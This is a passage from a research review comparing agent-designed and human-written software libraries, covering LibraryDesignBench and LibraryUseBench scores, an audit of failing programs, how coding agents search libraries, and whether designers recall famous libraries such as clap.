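| Tasks the designer has not seen | Most of them, but the samples also count | No, the maintainers choose the tasks |
| Consumers of different strengths | Three fairly similar models | Open models of many sizes |
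| Consumers with and without strong instructions | Only with production libraries | Different materials, not different instructions |
| A comparison that shows what the library adds | The production library and no library | Earlier versions of the same library |
| Repeated designs | Three per task | Not relevant to an existing library |
| A measure of the consumer's effort | Cost and tokens, reported apart from the score | Time, tokens and errors |
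| Direct tests of the library | No | No |
| A later change to the library or the program | No | New versions of the library, but no existing programs to update |

Some of the gaps in LibraryDesignBench could be filled cheaply. The benchmark already includes unseen problems, so scoring them separately requires no new runs. A second round with the short prompt would cost a few hundred dollars per designer and would show whether a library helps agents that aren't told to search it.

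Direct tests of clirs are harder because they bring back the problem of fixed names. One solution is to write a small adapter for each version, which translates the test's calls into the library's own. Agents could write the adapters, but then a test might fail because of a mistake in the adapter, so someone would have to check the failures. This would be worth the effort for a library like dompurify's replacement, where one missed attack matters more than many extra lines of code.

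Researchers could test how easy the finished programs are to maintain by changing their requirements. A new agent might have to add a third subcommand to another agent's `site-plan`, or update it to a version of clirs in which an option has a new default. The researchers could then measure how much code the agent changed and how many of the old tests still passed.

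## How do agent-designed libraries compare with human-written ones?

In LibraryDesignBench, two of the nine designer models scored higher than the human-written production libraries, but only one did so by a clear margin. Another model's libraries were worse than no library. The next table shows both parts of the score, tests passed and simplicity, for the eight models that worked in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness.

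| Library designed by | Score (95% interval) | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost to design one library | Consumer's cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 (48.0–49.9) | 86.6% | 0.645 | $9.62 | $0.174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 (46.4–48.5) | 86.1% | 0.627 | $14.81 | $0.198 |
| *People (production library)* | 46.6 (46.1–47.2) | 85.4% | 0.615 | – | $0.240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 (44.3–45.8) | 85.7% | 0.587 | $3.63 | $0.155 |
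| Kimi K3 | 44.0 (43.0–45.0) | 86.0% | 0.586 | $8.70 | $0.176 |
| GLM 5.3 | 41.8 (40.8–42.9) | 84.1% | 0.571 | $21.06 | $0.234 |
| Grok 4.6 | 39.7 (38.6–40.7) | 84.6% | 0.541 | $2.63 | $0.225 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.5 (37.8–39.2) | 85.2% | 0.516 | $0.30 | $0.150 |
| *No library* | 34.4 (33.9–34.9) | 86.4% | 0.463 | – | $0.098 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 (30.4–32.1) | 84.9% | 0.420 | $0.31 | $0.175 |

Opus 5.5's libraries scored 2.3 points higher than the production libraries overall, and the lead was similar with each of the three consumers (1.8 to 2.8 points). Fable 5.1's lead is small enough to be due to chance. All three consumers, including DeepSeek's own V4.1 Flash, scored lower with DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries than with no library.

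Consumers with no library passed more tests than with any library except Opus 5.5's, so the benefit of the libraries is shorter programs. Suppose a reference solution has 40 lines and a consumer's program exceeds it by the same factor on all four measures of simplicity. At the average simplicity for each condition, the program would have about 62 lines with Opus 5.5's library, 65 with the production library, 86 with no library and 95 with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The library from Opus 5.5, the best designer, would therefore save about three lines compared with the production library, and either would save more than 20 compared with no library.

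Every library also made programs more expensive to write than having no library. Agent-designed libraries were cheaper to use than production libraries, perhaps because they are smaller and give a consumer less to read. By the cost formula for tools, a library can't recover its design cost here, because each use costs more than writing the code from scratch. Its value has to come from making programs shorter, which may help if someone later has to read and change them.

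Spending more on the design did not reliably produce a better library. GLM 5.3's libraries cost twice as much as Opus 5.5's and scored seven points lower. Libraries by GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about the same, 30 cents each, but their scores also differed by seven points.

### Where libraries did harm

Agent-designed libraries did worst in Haskell. The benchmark pairs three Haskell tasks with 11 designer setups (nine models, two of which worked in two harnesses), and in about 70% of these 33 pairs, consumers scored lower with the library than without one. Models have probably seen much less Haskell than Python in training, so both the designers and the consumers may be weaker at it. Haskell is also concise. An experienced programmer can write a basic set of parsing functions in a few dozen lines, so a library saves less code. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

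On three of the 15 tasks, consumers scored higher with no library than with the human-written production library. With Opus 5.5's libraries, they also scored 3.2 points below the no-library condition on these tasks. The overall result implies that they averaged about 19 points above that condition with Opus 5.5's libraries on the other 12 tasks. The benchmark's problems favour libraries, so harmful libraries may be more common in ordinary work.

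The designer's harness can matter as much as the model. Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 in mini-SWE-agent but 39.9 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, where it was level with Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Astra lost only one point when it moved to OpenAI's Codex. Part of Fable's drop may have little to do with design. In Claude Code, its average simplicity and test results were close to Kimi K3's, but its score was four points lower. A few extremely bad libraries can cause such a gap, and the unusually wide interval around Fable's score (37.4–42.4) is consistent with this. A library that won't install scores zero on all its programs, which happened to about 170 of the experiment's 28,314 programs. If many of those were Fable's, its designs in Claude Code were better than its score indicates.

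Harness effects in other experiments are smaller. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed about four percentage points fewer tasks in Claude Code than in Snowflake's own harness, which the company sells, while Claude Sonnet 5 did equally well in both. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 performed similarly in Claude Code and another harness. Fable's drop is therefore unusually large, and Claude Code may not have the same effect on other models.

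### Do the designers recall famous libraries?

On 11 of the 15 tasks, the designers arrived at the same abstractions as the production library. An abstraction here is a concept that the library's users have to think in terms of, such as clap's `Command`, which contains a list of `Arg`s. Orlanski and colleagues inspected the libraries themselves and had an agent verify the result, so the count depends partly on how similar they required the abstractions to be.

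The resemblance is obvious in clirs. clap offers two styles, a "builder" style and a "derive" style. A counted `-v` option looks like this in each:

```rust
// Builder
Command::new("inspect")
    .arg(Arg::new("verbose").short('v').action(ArgAction::Count))

// Derive
#[derive(Parser)]
struct Inspect {
    #[arg(short, action = ArgAction::Count)]
    verbose: u8,
}
```

With clap's builder interface, a programmer describes the command line in a chain of calls and later fetches each value by name. With its derive interface, the programmer declares a data structure, and clap generates the code that fills it in. Programs that use derive are usually shorter, and the benchmark's reference solutions use derive, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both copied the builder interface.

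Sina's *AI写的代码库，AI自己会用吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the benchmark, suggests that models have seen so many mature libraries in training that they reproduce "standard answers" from memory instead of working out what would suit the agents using the library. On this view, Opus 5.5's score shows how well it remembers good human designs and is little evidence that it can create good designs of its own.

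Some of the resemblance would occur even without any memory of clap. Every command-line parser has to deal with commands, options and values, and the specification mentions all of these. The builder style is also easier to write than clap's derive style, which relies on a kind of macro that Rust requires to be in a separate package. Imitation is not necessarily a mistake, since consumers may find a familiar interface easier to use.

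The shared names are harder to attribute to independent design. In Codex, Astra's libraries reproduced an average of 19.4% of the production libraries' public names exactly. `Command` is an obvious name for a command, but few people would independently come up with `ArgAction::Count`. The percentage understates the copying of common features, because a library like pandas has many public names that most programs never use.

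Other experiments show that models can recall whole codebases. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build software from specifications based on public codebases, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the agents' code also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, close relatives of these three Claude models, were the only designers to outscore the production libraries in LibraryDesignBench. This fits the recall objection, but even the three Claude models exceeded 50% on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

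A low overlap doesn't rule out recall, either. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a function that identifies a credit card's brand from its leading digits. One model's code behaved the same as the version in its training data on 9 of 10 inputs, although the two had almost no text in common. Code from a second model, used for comparison, matched on none.

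According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, however, initial tests by the research organizations Epoch AI and METR suggested that memorization did not dominate the results when models rebuilt existing open-source programs without access to the source code. The two organizations could not rule out that it contributed. A design is also much easier to remember than an implementation. The interface of clap is far smaller than its source code, and it appears in every program that uses clap. A model could know the interface thoroughly and still have to write the parser itself, as the designers of clirs did.

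The objection matters little to someone who needs a command-line parser, because they can already use clap. It matters more for a library that handles one company's data and rules, where there may be no well-known design for the agent to recall.

### How to separate recall from design

A direct test would use a subject with no established library, such as the timetable rules of an invented railway. Human experts and agents would write libraries from the same specification in the same time, and the same consumers would use both. Since an unfamiliar subject may be harder for everyone, researchers would also need to run the experiment on a familiar subject and compare how much each group's results change. Suppose both groups' libraries add 12 points to the no-library score in the familiar subject. If both add only 8 in the unfamiliar one, the subject is probably just harder. If the experts'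 libraries still add 12 and the agents' add 3, the agents were relying on memory much more than the experts.

A test that takes less work would keep a familiar subject but change a requirement so that the well-known design no longer fits. In the video converter FFmpeg, for example, an option applies to the next file on the command line, so the order of options matters, but clap is built mainly for options whose order doesn't matter. A designer that reasoned from FFmpeg's requirement would probably attach options to files. One that relied on memory would be more likely to keep clap's `Command` and `Arg` and leave each consumer to work out which option belongs to which file.

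The closest existing evidence comes from tests in unfamiliar programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on 80 simple problems in several "esoteric" languages, which have very little public code and no practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change their contents, and handle input, output and loops. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript but at most 11% in the esoteric languages.

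Those models did not work as coding agents. Sharma and colleagues tested agents that could edit files, run their code and make up to three attempts at each problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, and GPT-5.4 solved 79. Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, they wrote Python programs that generated it. On one problem, Opus 4.6's handwritten 1,884-byte program failed, so it wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed. When the researchers prohibited generators, Opus 4.6 solved only 27 problems and GPT-5.4 only 29.

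The researchers then gave weaker agents a small library of general helper functions from the strong agents' work, such as functions for allocating memory cells and printing decimal numbers. The library contained no solutions to the problems.

| Consumer | Brainfuck problems solved alone (of 80) | With written advice | With advice and the helper library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
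| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

This is good evidence that strong agents can write helper code useful to other agents, even in an area with few examples to copy. It is weaker evidence about library design, because the researchers selected and assembled the functions, the problems are standard exercises, and the agents had to solve them but didn't have to keep their programs simple. People have also written Brainfuck generators before, so the idea may not have been new to the models.

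Recall probably explains much of what the designers did in LibraryDesignBench, but they may not be limited to it. When Orlanski and colleagues gave Astra detailed guidance on designing for agents, it copied fewer names and scored slightly higher.

### An audit of 810 programs

Orlanski and colleagues also investigated why consumers' programs failed tests and contained unnecessary code. They sampled three programs for each library by six of the designers, or 810 programs in all (135 per designer). Each program passed some tests, failed others, and was longer than the reference solution. GPT-5.6 Luna examined each program together with the library, the consumer's log, the test results and the reference solution. It looked for the smallest library change that would have prevented the problem, and named one main cause for the extra code and one for the failed tests.

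The results are therefore one model's judgements. Nobody compared them with human labels or repeated the audit to see whether the answers agreed, and Luna did not run the alternatives it considered better. Luna was also one of the three consumers, so it may have counted as library faults some difficulties that another model would not have had. The sample has no programs written with production libraries, so the audit can't show whether the same faults are less common in human-written libraries.

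In the next table, the example for coverage comes from the benchmark, and the others are invented.

| Category | What is wrong | Example in clirs | Main cause of extra code | Main cause of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nothing close to the needed function exists | No support for shortening `--verbose` to `--verb` | 116 (14%) | 131 (16%) |
| Correctness | The function exists but has a bug or is too slow | `-n=docs` yields `=docs`, although the README promises `docs` | 27 (3%) | 131 (16%) |
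| Rigidity | The function nearly fits but can't be adapted | Help text is always 80 columns wide, and `site-plan` needs 72 | 284 (35%) | 139 (17%) |
| Verbosity | The function fits but takes too much code to use | Each value takes several calls to fetch, convert and check | 234 (29%) | 62 (8%) |
| Deliverability | A simpler way exists, but the consumer doesn't find or understand it | The README doesn't mention that an option group is optional by default | 149 (18%) | 347 (43%) |

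Coverage includes functions that users would expect even though the specification didn't name them. One example is matching shortened options, which takes one setting in clap but which most versions of clirs don't make easy. Without this feature, a consumer has to compare the typed text with every option, check that exactly one matches, and report an error if not. On the problems that needed it, the versions without it scored 16.7 points lower than the others. Some of that gap may be due to other weaknesses, since a designer that forgets one feature may well have made other mistakes.

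Library bugs led to failed tests much more often than to extra code. This makes sense, because a consumer can write its own version if it notices a bug, but otherwise it will submit a program that gives wrong answers. Luna attributed failed tests to wrong library output in 33 of the 135 programs that used Grok 4.6's libraries, but in only 9 of those that used Astra's.

Rigidity and verbosity together account for 64% of the main causes of extra code. In 215 of the 284 cases of rigidity, the library had a fixed way of doing something, such as ordering, rounding or formatting, and no setting to change it. If the library fixes the width of help text, for example, a consumer that needs 72 columns may have to write all of the help formatting itself. In 162 of the 234 cases of verbosity, the library lacked a single function for a series of steps that many programs would need. In another 61, using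 the library took at least as much code as doing the work by hand.

The distinction between rigid and missing functions is less firm than the percentages make it look. A help function with a fixed width of 80 columns is rigid, but it also lacks a width setting. If Luna had counted every missing setting as a missing function, coverage would have been the largest category instead of one of the smaller ones. Either label leads to much the same advice, that designers should let consumers change the library's fixed choices.

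The most common cause of failed tests was an incomplete explanation of how to use a function, which accounted for 188 of the 810 cases. The consumer had found the right function but lacked information it needed, such as a default, a required setting or a condition on the input. For example, `site-plan` must reject a command line with no lifetime option. If clirs treats a group as optional by default and the README doesn't mention this, a consumer can declare the group correctly in every other way and still fail the test.

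The figure of 188 is probably too high. The audit matched every failure to a library change that would have prevented it, even when the consumer had made a mistake in its own logic. A more detailed README could in theory prevent almost any mistake, so the consumer's own errors were likely to be put in this category. Consumers without a library failed about as many tests, so misunderstandings of a library may largely replace the mistakes that consumers would have made in their own code.

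### Rebuilding what the library already had

In a separate analysis of 180 programs, Orlanski and colleagues examined 13,562 lines in which consumers had rebuilt functions themselves. Agents collected the evidence, and the researchers labelled the lines by hand. Of these lines, 41% repeated something that was already in the library but was hidden or broken.

This seems to conflict with the audit, where deliverability and correctness, the categories closest to "hidden or broken", were together the main cause of extra code in only 22% of the programs. But the audit measured the share of programs, and the other analysis measured the share of lines. A consumer that can't find a function may rebuild all of it, while a wordy interface may add only a few lines. Suppose a wordy interface adds 15 unnecessary lines to each of eight programs, and missing an existing function adds 40 to each of two others.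 Missed functions are then the main cause in 20% of the programs but account for 40% of the 200 unnecessary lines.

The two analyses also cover different code. Lines that only connect one library call to another make a program longer but don't rebuild anything, so the line count probably leaves out much of what the audit counts as verbosity. Some cases could also be classified either way. If clirs has a text-wrapping function but uses it only inside its help formatter, a consumer that writes its own has repeated a hidden function, while the formatter would count as rigid in the audit because it doesn't expose its inner steps. Both figures can therefore be roughly right. Adding settings and shortcuts might improve more of the programs, but fixing existing functions and making them easier to find could remove a large share of the rebuilt code without adding features.

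## How do agents search a library, and why do they rewrite what it offers?

Consumers write unnecessary code even with a mature, well-documented library. With the production libraries in LibraryDesignBench, their programs had an average simplicity of only 0.615. In an experiment called LibraryUseBench, Orlanski and colleagues kept the production libraries and varied the consumer model to study how the consumer contributes to this problem.

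Eight models wrote each of the 242 programs three times. They were Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, two DeepSeek models and GLM 5.3 Flash. All received the short prompt, which contains only the instructions to use the library and write little code. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 66.9. A program that passes every test but is 1.5 times the size of the reference solution would score about the same, so even the best model probably wrote much more code than an expert would.

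Scores seem to depend more on the agent using the library than on the library itself. With the same prompt, Luna scored 37.0, 30 points below Opus 5.5, whereas the best and worst designers in LibraryDesignBench were 18 points apart. Some of the 30-point gap may come from the harness, since Luna worked in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 5.5 may also write more compact code whether or not it has a library, but LibraryUseBench has no run without one to test this.

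### Looking for names they already know

Orlanski and colleagues analysed the logs of these eight runs and of six runs with Luna in Codex, which together contain 412,802 shell commands from 10,164 attempts. They sorted the commands that touched the library into searches, file listings, and reads of documentation, examples or source code. Their labels matched manual labels for 59 of 60 commands.

Agents usually searched with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given piece of text. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, such as `RevoluteJointBuilder` for the physics library rapier. Only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. A typical agent searched for a function it expected to exist, read the source code around it, and then searched for the next name.

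Agents tend to search for names they remember and seldom for the words of the task. This works well when they remember the right name, such as clap's `ArgGroup` for a set of options like the lifetime options in `site-plan`. It doesn't work well when a version of clirs uses a different name, although searching for the task's words "exactly one" might lead to the right paragraph of the README. The same habit limits agents in famous libraries, because they don't search for features they have forgotten or never knew.

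Sometimes agents didn't look at the library at all. With the short prompt, Luna never opened the library's folder in 24% of its attempts, and in another 24% it only listed the files or checked the version number. It skipped only well-known libraries, including beautifulsoup4 in 85% of attempts and pandas in 76%. But 92% of the programs it wrote this way still imported the library, so Luna was relying on its memory of how the library worked.

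Models that read more of the library did not necessarily use it better. Opus 5.5, which scored higher, opened an average of 1.4 library files per attempt, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash opened 4.9. A model that already knows a library well has less to look up. If much of Opus 5.5's high score depends on knowing the library beforehand, its lead could shrink with one it has never seen.

### A built-in function that seemed to be missing

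One program uses tantivy, a Rust library for text search, and needs stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that a search for "connect" also finds "connected". In one attempt, Luna searched the source code for `Stemmer` but kept only the first 100 lines of output, which cut off the lines where tantivy registers its ready-made stemmers. Luna concluded that tantivy had no built-in stemming, and its program scored 0.

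Luna made this mistake at low reasoning effort, which limits how much text the model generates while working through a problem. In all six attempts at medium and high effort, it found the built-in option, `en_stem`, and scored between 79 and 96. The search term was good, so a better name would not have helped.

In many other cases, Luna decided that a feature was missing without looking for it. When it claimed that a library lacked something, it first did so before writing any code 88% to 91% of the time. In a sample of 150 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, only 22% to 38% of these claims followed a search for the feature. Most of the claims were therefore guesses, though some may have been correct.

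### More effort or stricter instructions

Orlanski and colleagues tried two ways of improving Luna's use of production libraries. They first varied its reasoning effort while keeping the full instructions.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Tests passed | Library files read | Steps per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.8 | 51.4% | 2.0 | 15 | $0.023 |
| Medium | 38.9 | 69.6% | 5.7 | 27 | $0.055 |
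| High | 45.5 | 84.5% | 14.8 | 47 | $0.149 |

More effort mainly made the programs more correct. It also made Luna read more of the library, but this may not be why it passed more tests. At high effort, Luna passed 86.1% of the tests with no library, so it can write correct programs without reading one. At low effort, it may have planned and checked its work less carefully in general. A low-effort run without a library would help separate these explanations.

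Deeper reading also led agents to rely more on the library's internal files. Agents tend to import a function from wherever they found it, even if the library offers a shorter, public path. The share of Rust programs with such imports rose from 4% at low effort to 21% at high effort. These programs may break if the library's maintainers reorganize its internal files.

The researchers then kept the effort high and compared four prompts. The next table also covers the functions and types that the reference solution uses from the library, which are a rough guide to what would have been useful. Luna counts as having "seen" one if its name appeared anywhere in the output of a command that read the library.

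| Main instructions | Score | Useful functions used | Seen but not used | Neither seen nor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the library and write little code (short prompt) | 37.0 | 55% | 9% | 36% |
| Read the documentation and examples first | 36.5 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Also search before choosing a function, then replace your own code with library calls where possible | 44.3 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
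| Also match every requirement to part of the library before writing (full instructions) | 45.5 | 78% | 17% | 5% |

Average simplicity rose from 0.487 with the short prompt to 0.604 with the full instructions, while the share of tests passed fell slightly, from 85.9% to 84.5%. The stricter instructions therefore improved Luna's use of the library but not the correctness of its programs. They also raised the cost per program from $0.082 to $0.149.

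The second row shows that telling Luna to read first cut the share of useful functions it never saw from 36% to 14%, but didn't improve its score. It left many of the functions it now saw unused. The score rose only when the prompt also included instructions to search for each operation and to replace handwritten code. The prompts differ in several ways, so the results can't show which instruction raised the score.

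Even the full instructions had a limited effect on what Luna did after its program worked. Luna mentioned the required final check for replaceable code in 56% of attempts but opened the library again in only 40%. It also rarely returned to the library after an error, reading a library file within three commands of a failed run in fewer than 11% of attempts.

### Functions that agents see but don't use

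With the short prompt, Luna missed useful functions mainly because it never came across them. With the full instructions, it saw nearly all of them, including most of those it failed to use. The audit of 810 programs written with agent-designed libraries had a similar result. Extra code was attributed to the consumer not coming across a function in only one program, compared with 96 where the consumer had seen a suitable function but didn't recognize or remember it.

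"Seen" is generous, because it includes names buried in hundreds of lines of search results. Luna may also have found another function that worked as well as the one in the reference solution. Failing to use a function was therefore not always a mistake.

Ma and colleagues, who gave agents series of five programming tasks in one codebase, also distinguished code that agents never found from code they found but didn't use. One of the two kinds of function that agents could reuse had been in the codebase from the start and was never named in the instructions. Agents opened 83.6% of the relevant functions of this kind in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth. Combinations of model and harness that read more of the code found more of these functions, and agents were more likely to call a function if they had opened it.

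The other kind was the agent's own earlier functions, which it often failed to call even though it had opened nearly all of them. More searching could therefore help agents reuse other people's code, but it would do little to make them call functions they have already read.

Neither experiment shows why agents rewrite code they have seen. One plausible reason is that, for a single task, writing a short function again can take less work than learning how an existing one behaves. The extra code makes more work later, when someone has to read it or fix the same bug in two places.

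### Which libraries do models choose?

In all of these experiments, the library was already in the agent's folder. When nobody specifies a library, the model has to choose one, and its familiarity with the options can determine whether it uses a new library at all.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to solve 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The models chose established libraries much more often than newer ones. They used pandas, released in 2010, in 58% of the tasks, but never used Polars, a newer library for similar work that was gaining stars on the code-sharing site GitHub twice as fast as pandas. When asked for the initial code for a web server, the models used the older library Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

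Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, which the researchers also consider a sign of low diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34. But the models also used libraries that a task's reference solution doesn't. NumPy, a numerical library, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The prompt's requirement to use an external library may have encouraged this, but the researchers found similar preferences with other wordings.

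A model's stated library preferences do not reliably predict which libraries it will use. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best libraries for five kinds of project, then compared the rankings with the libraries the model used in its own code. The agreement was statistically significant in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project type.

Agents working in real codebases have less freedom to choose. Twist and Zhang's *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) covers 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 1,832 codebases in four languages. Five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, wrote them. The agent added a line importing a library in 29.5% of the pull requests. This understates how often agents use libraries, since an agent can call a library that the file already imports without adding a new line.

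Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library to the project's dependencies, the outside packages it needs to run. Many of these libraries were tools for testing and development. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid new dependencies because they have trouble installing packages.

The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries in total. The researchers contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in the earlier experiment, but the two results are hardly comparable. In the earlier experiment, a single model wrote short Python programs from scratch. The agents in the later study worked on many existing projects in several languages, where developers had usually chosen the libraries already, so the variety may largely reflect those developers' choices.

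The 1.3% is the more important figure for the maker of a new library. Agents seldom add a library to an existing project on their own, so a new one will mostly reach them because a person installed it or told them to use it.

### Unfamiliar and changed libraries

An agent given an unfamiliar library can't rely on its memory, and finding the right functions is only part of the difficulty. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the need to search by putting descriptions of all the necessary functions in the prompt. They tested older models on two recent Python libraries, numba-cuda and ndonnx. On the 187 numba-cuda problems, the descriptions raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models tested, only from 30.0% to 39.0%.

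In one failure on ndonnx, a smaller model had to multiply an array by a number. According to its description, `ndonnx.multiply` needs at least one input of the library's own array type, and the prompt also described the function that converts other arrays. The model skipped the conversion, and its program crashed. Current agents would probably do better, because they can run the program, read the error message and try again, which these models could not do. In some of the successes without descriptions, the models had written equivalent code themselves, so those successes did not depend on knowing the library.

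When a library changes, a model's memory of it may be wrong. SciPy, for example, removed `scipy.histogram`, so programs now have to call `numpy.histogram` instead. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 updates that added, changed or removed functions. When the models were given only a short note about the update, 74.6% of their programs at least partly followed it, and 42.6% of those ran, or roughly a third of all the programs. Full documentation raised the 42.6% figure to 66.4%.

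Among the programs that didn't follow the update, 42.1% left out the required function altogether and 16.4% used the old one, so reliance on the old function was not the main cause of failure. Having the models check their own code against the documentation helped, which is another reason to expect better results from agents that can test their work.

There is less evidence on agents. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models and agents on projects that use large Python libraries created since March 2024. Models working without an agent's tools solved 6.1% to 8.9% of the programming problems and passed 17% to 25% of the tests. Claude Code, the best agent, scored 34.2%, which is higher than the models on either measure. Even so, the most common errors were misusing the library's functions and breaking its rules about data. The libraries were popular and some of the models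 had training data from well into 2025, so the libraries may not have been entirely new to them.

Any fixed set of "new" functions may be familiar to models trained later. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) has 1,670 tasks on 856 functions that Python libraries added or changed after December 2023, a date chosen to suit the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A current model may have seen many of these functions in training.

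The agent-designed libraries in LibraryDesignBench avoid this problem, since no model can have seen them. Consumers scored slightly higher with Opus 5.5's libraries than with the familiar production libraries, so an unfamiliar library doesn't have to be a serious obstacle. But many of these libraries resembled well-known ones, and the consumers had the full instructions. An agent with only a short prompt would probably still open an unfamiliar library, since Luna skipped only famous ones. It would be more likely to search for names it remembers from clap or pandas, and to write its own code when it doesn't find them.

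## What makes a library easier for agents to use?

A consumer's training is fixed, but a designer can find out which names and calls the consumer is likely to use and build the library around them. Orlanski and colleagues tried this with one designer, GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Astra wrote every library in LibraryDesignBench twice, once from the usual specification and once with a page of extra guidance added. The same three consumers then wrote programs with both sets of libraries.

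### Starting from the consumer's program

The usual instructions describe the library's users as coding agents and the senior engineers who review their work. The guidance omits the engineers and states that people don't need to understand the library at all, which is a drawback if someone later has to maintain it. It also reveals that the benchmark scores consumers by how little code they write while passing hidden tests.

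Before writing any of the library, Astra has to sketch 10 to 15 programs that a consumer might want to write. Each sketch is three to eight lines long and calls library functions that don't exist yet. A sketch isn't finished if it still contains a loop, a branch or a helper function that the library could provide. Every library function called in the sketches then becomes part of the interface, with the same name and arguments.

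Once the library works, Astra tests it on subagents, separate agents that it starts for one job each. A subagent receives a task, the installed library and its README, but nothing about the design. It might need 12 lines to declare the lifetime options that the sketch for `site-plan` declares in one, call a function that doesn't exist, or have to search the reference documentation. In each case, Astra changes the library and tests it again, until a new subagent arrives at the sketch without help. The sketches become runnable example files, and the README opens with them.

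The guidance also has firm views on style. It asks for one function per task, defaults that suit the common case, and error handling inside the call. It prefers a large, flat set of functions to layers of small parts. In clirs, Astra replaced chains of builder calls with single calls. This invented example shows what such a change might look like for two of `site-plan`'s lifetime options:

```rust
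// Builder chain
Command::new("site-plan")
    .arg(Arg::new("days").long("days"))
    .arg(Arg::new("forever").long("forever").action(ArgAction::SetTrue))
    .group(ArgGroup::new("lifetime")
        .args(["days", "forever"])
        .required(true))

// Single call
parse("site-plan (--days DAYS | --forever)")
```

With the builder, the consumer has to know that option groups exist, what they are called, and that a group is optional unless the program says otherwise. With the single call, it only has to know the notation that programs already use in their help text, which models have seen many times. An earlier human-written library, docopt, also builds a parser from a program's usage text.

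### A modest gain at nearly twice the design cost

| Libraries by GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Usual instructions | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| Production library's public names reproduced exactly | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Cost to design one library | $4.51 | $8.24 |

The score rose with all three consumers and in three of the four languages, and consumers' costs hardly changed. If the guided libraries vary as much between runs as the others, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1.2 to 3.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The guided libraries still scored slightly below the production libraries (46.6) and 2.5 points below the ones Claude Opus 5.5 designed without guidance.

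Orlanski and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. Simpler programs added 2.5 points, and a lower share of passed tests took away 0.9. The total is 1.6 points rather than 2.3 because the split weights languages equally, while the score weights tasks equally. TypeScript, for example, has only one of the 15 tasks but counts for a quarter of the split. The lower total implies that the guidance helped less in TypeScript and Haskell, taken together, than in Python and Rust.

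The loss of correctness is small and may be due to chance, but it could also be a side effect of the style. When a single call handles the unusual cases, the consumer may never learn how, and so may not notice when the task requires different handling.

Because Astra received all of the guidance at once, the experiment can't show which steps helped. The whole gain might come from testing on subagents, or from the sketches. Astra also spent an extra $3.73 per library, and some of the improvement may have come from doing more work of any kind. Knowing that short programs score well could also have helped by itself. Under the guidance, the designer also bases its sketches partly on the sample programs in the specification, and those programs count towards the score. A useful control would give Astra the same budget and the sentence about scoring, but none of the steps.

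The fall in shared names shows that the guidance made Astra copy less from libraries like clap. This could have made its libraries harder to use, since agents often search for names they remember, but the shorter programs evidently more than made up for any such loss. The subagent tests may also have helped, because a designer can learn from a wrong guess which name an agent expects. However, the subagents were presumably copies of Astra, which is a stronger model than the three consumers. A designer that tested its library on weaker models from other companies might find different wrong guesses.

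### Documentation written for models

Documentation is easier to change than an interface, because no existing program depends on it. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, proposed that websites publish a file for models, since an ordinary web page makes its content hard to find among menus, advertisements and scripts. According to the proposal's 2026 revision, coding agents now routinely fetch library documentation. The argument for such a file is about format, so it would apply even if agents and people needed the same information.

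Wijaya, Bolano and colleagues (2025) argued in *ReadMe.LLM* that models need different content as well. They proposed a file with a few rules for the model, a short description of the library, and function signatures paired with examples. To decide what to include, they tried different materials on two libraries that models had little knowledge of: Supervision, for computer vision, and DigitalRF, for radio recordings.

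In the first Supervision task, five models from 2024 and early 2025 had to write code that finds the cars in a photograph, labels each with a confidence score and saves a cropped picture of it. The models worked as chatbots, not agents. An attempt succeeded if the code worked after at most three rounds of pasted error messages and used the library's own functions instead of rebuilding them.

The models succeeded in about 30% of attempts with no documentation and in 96% with examples alone. On DigitalRF, they succeeded in 64% of attempts with either examples alone or function code alone. They did poorly with only the libraries' ordinary READMEs, and Wijaya and colleagues concluded that models respond badly to documentation written for people.

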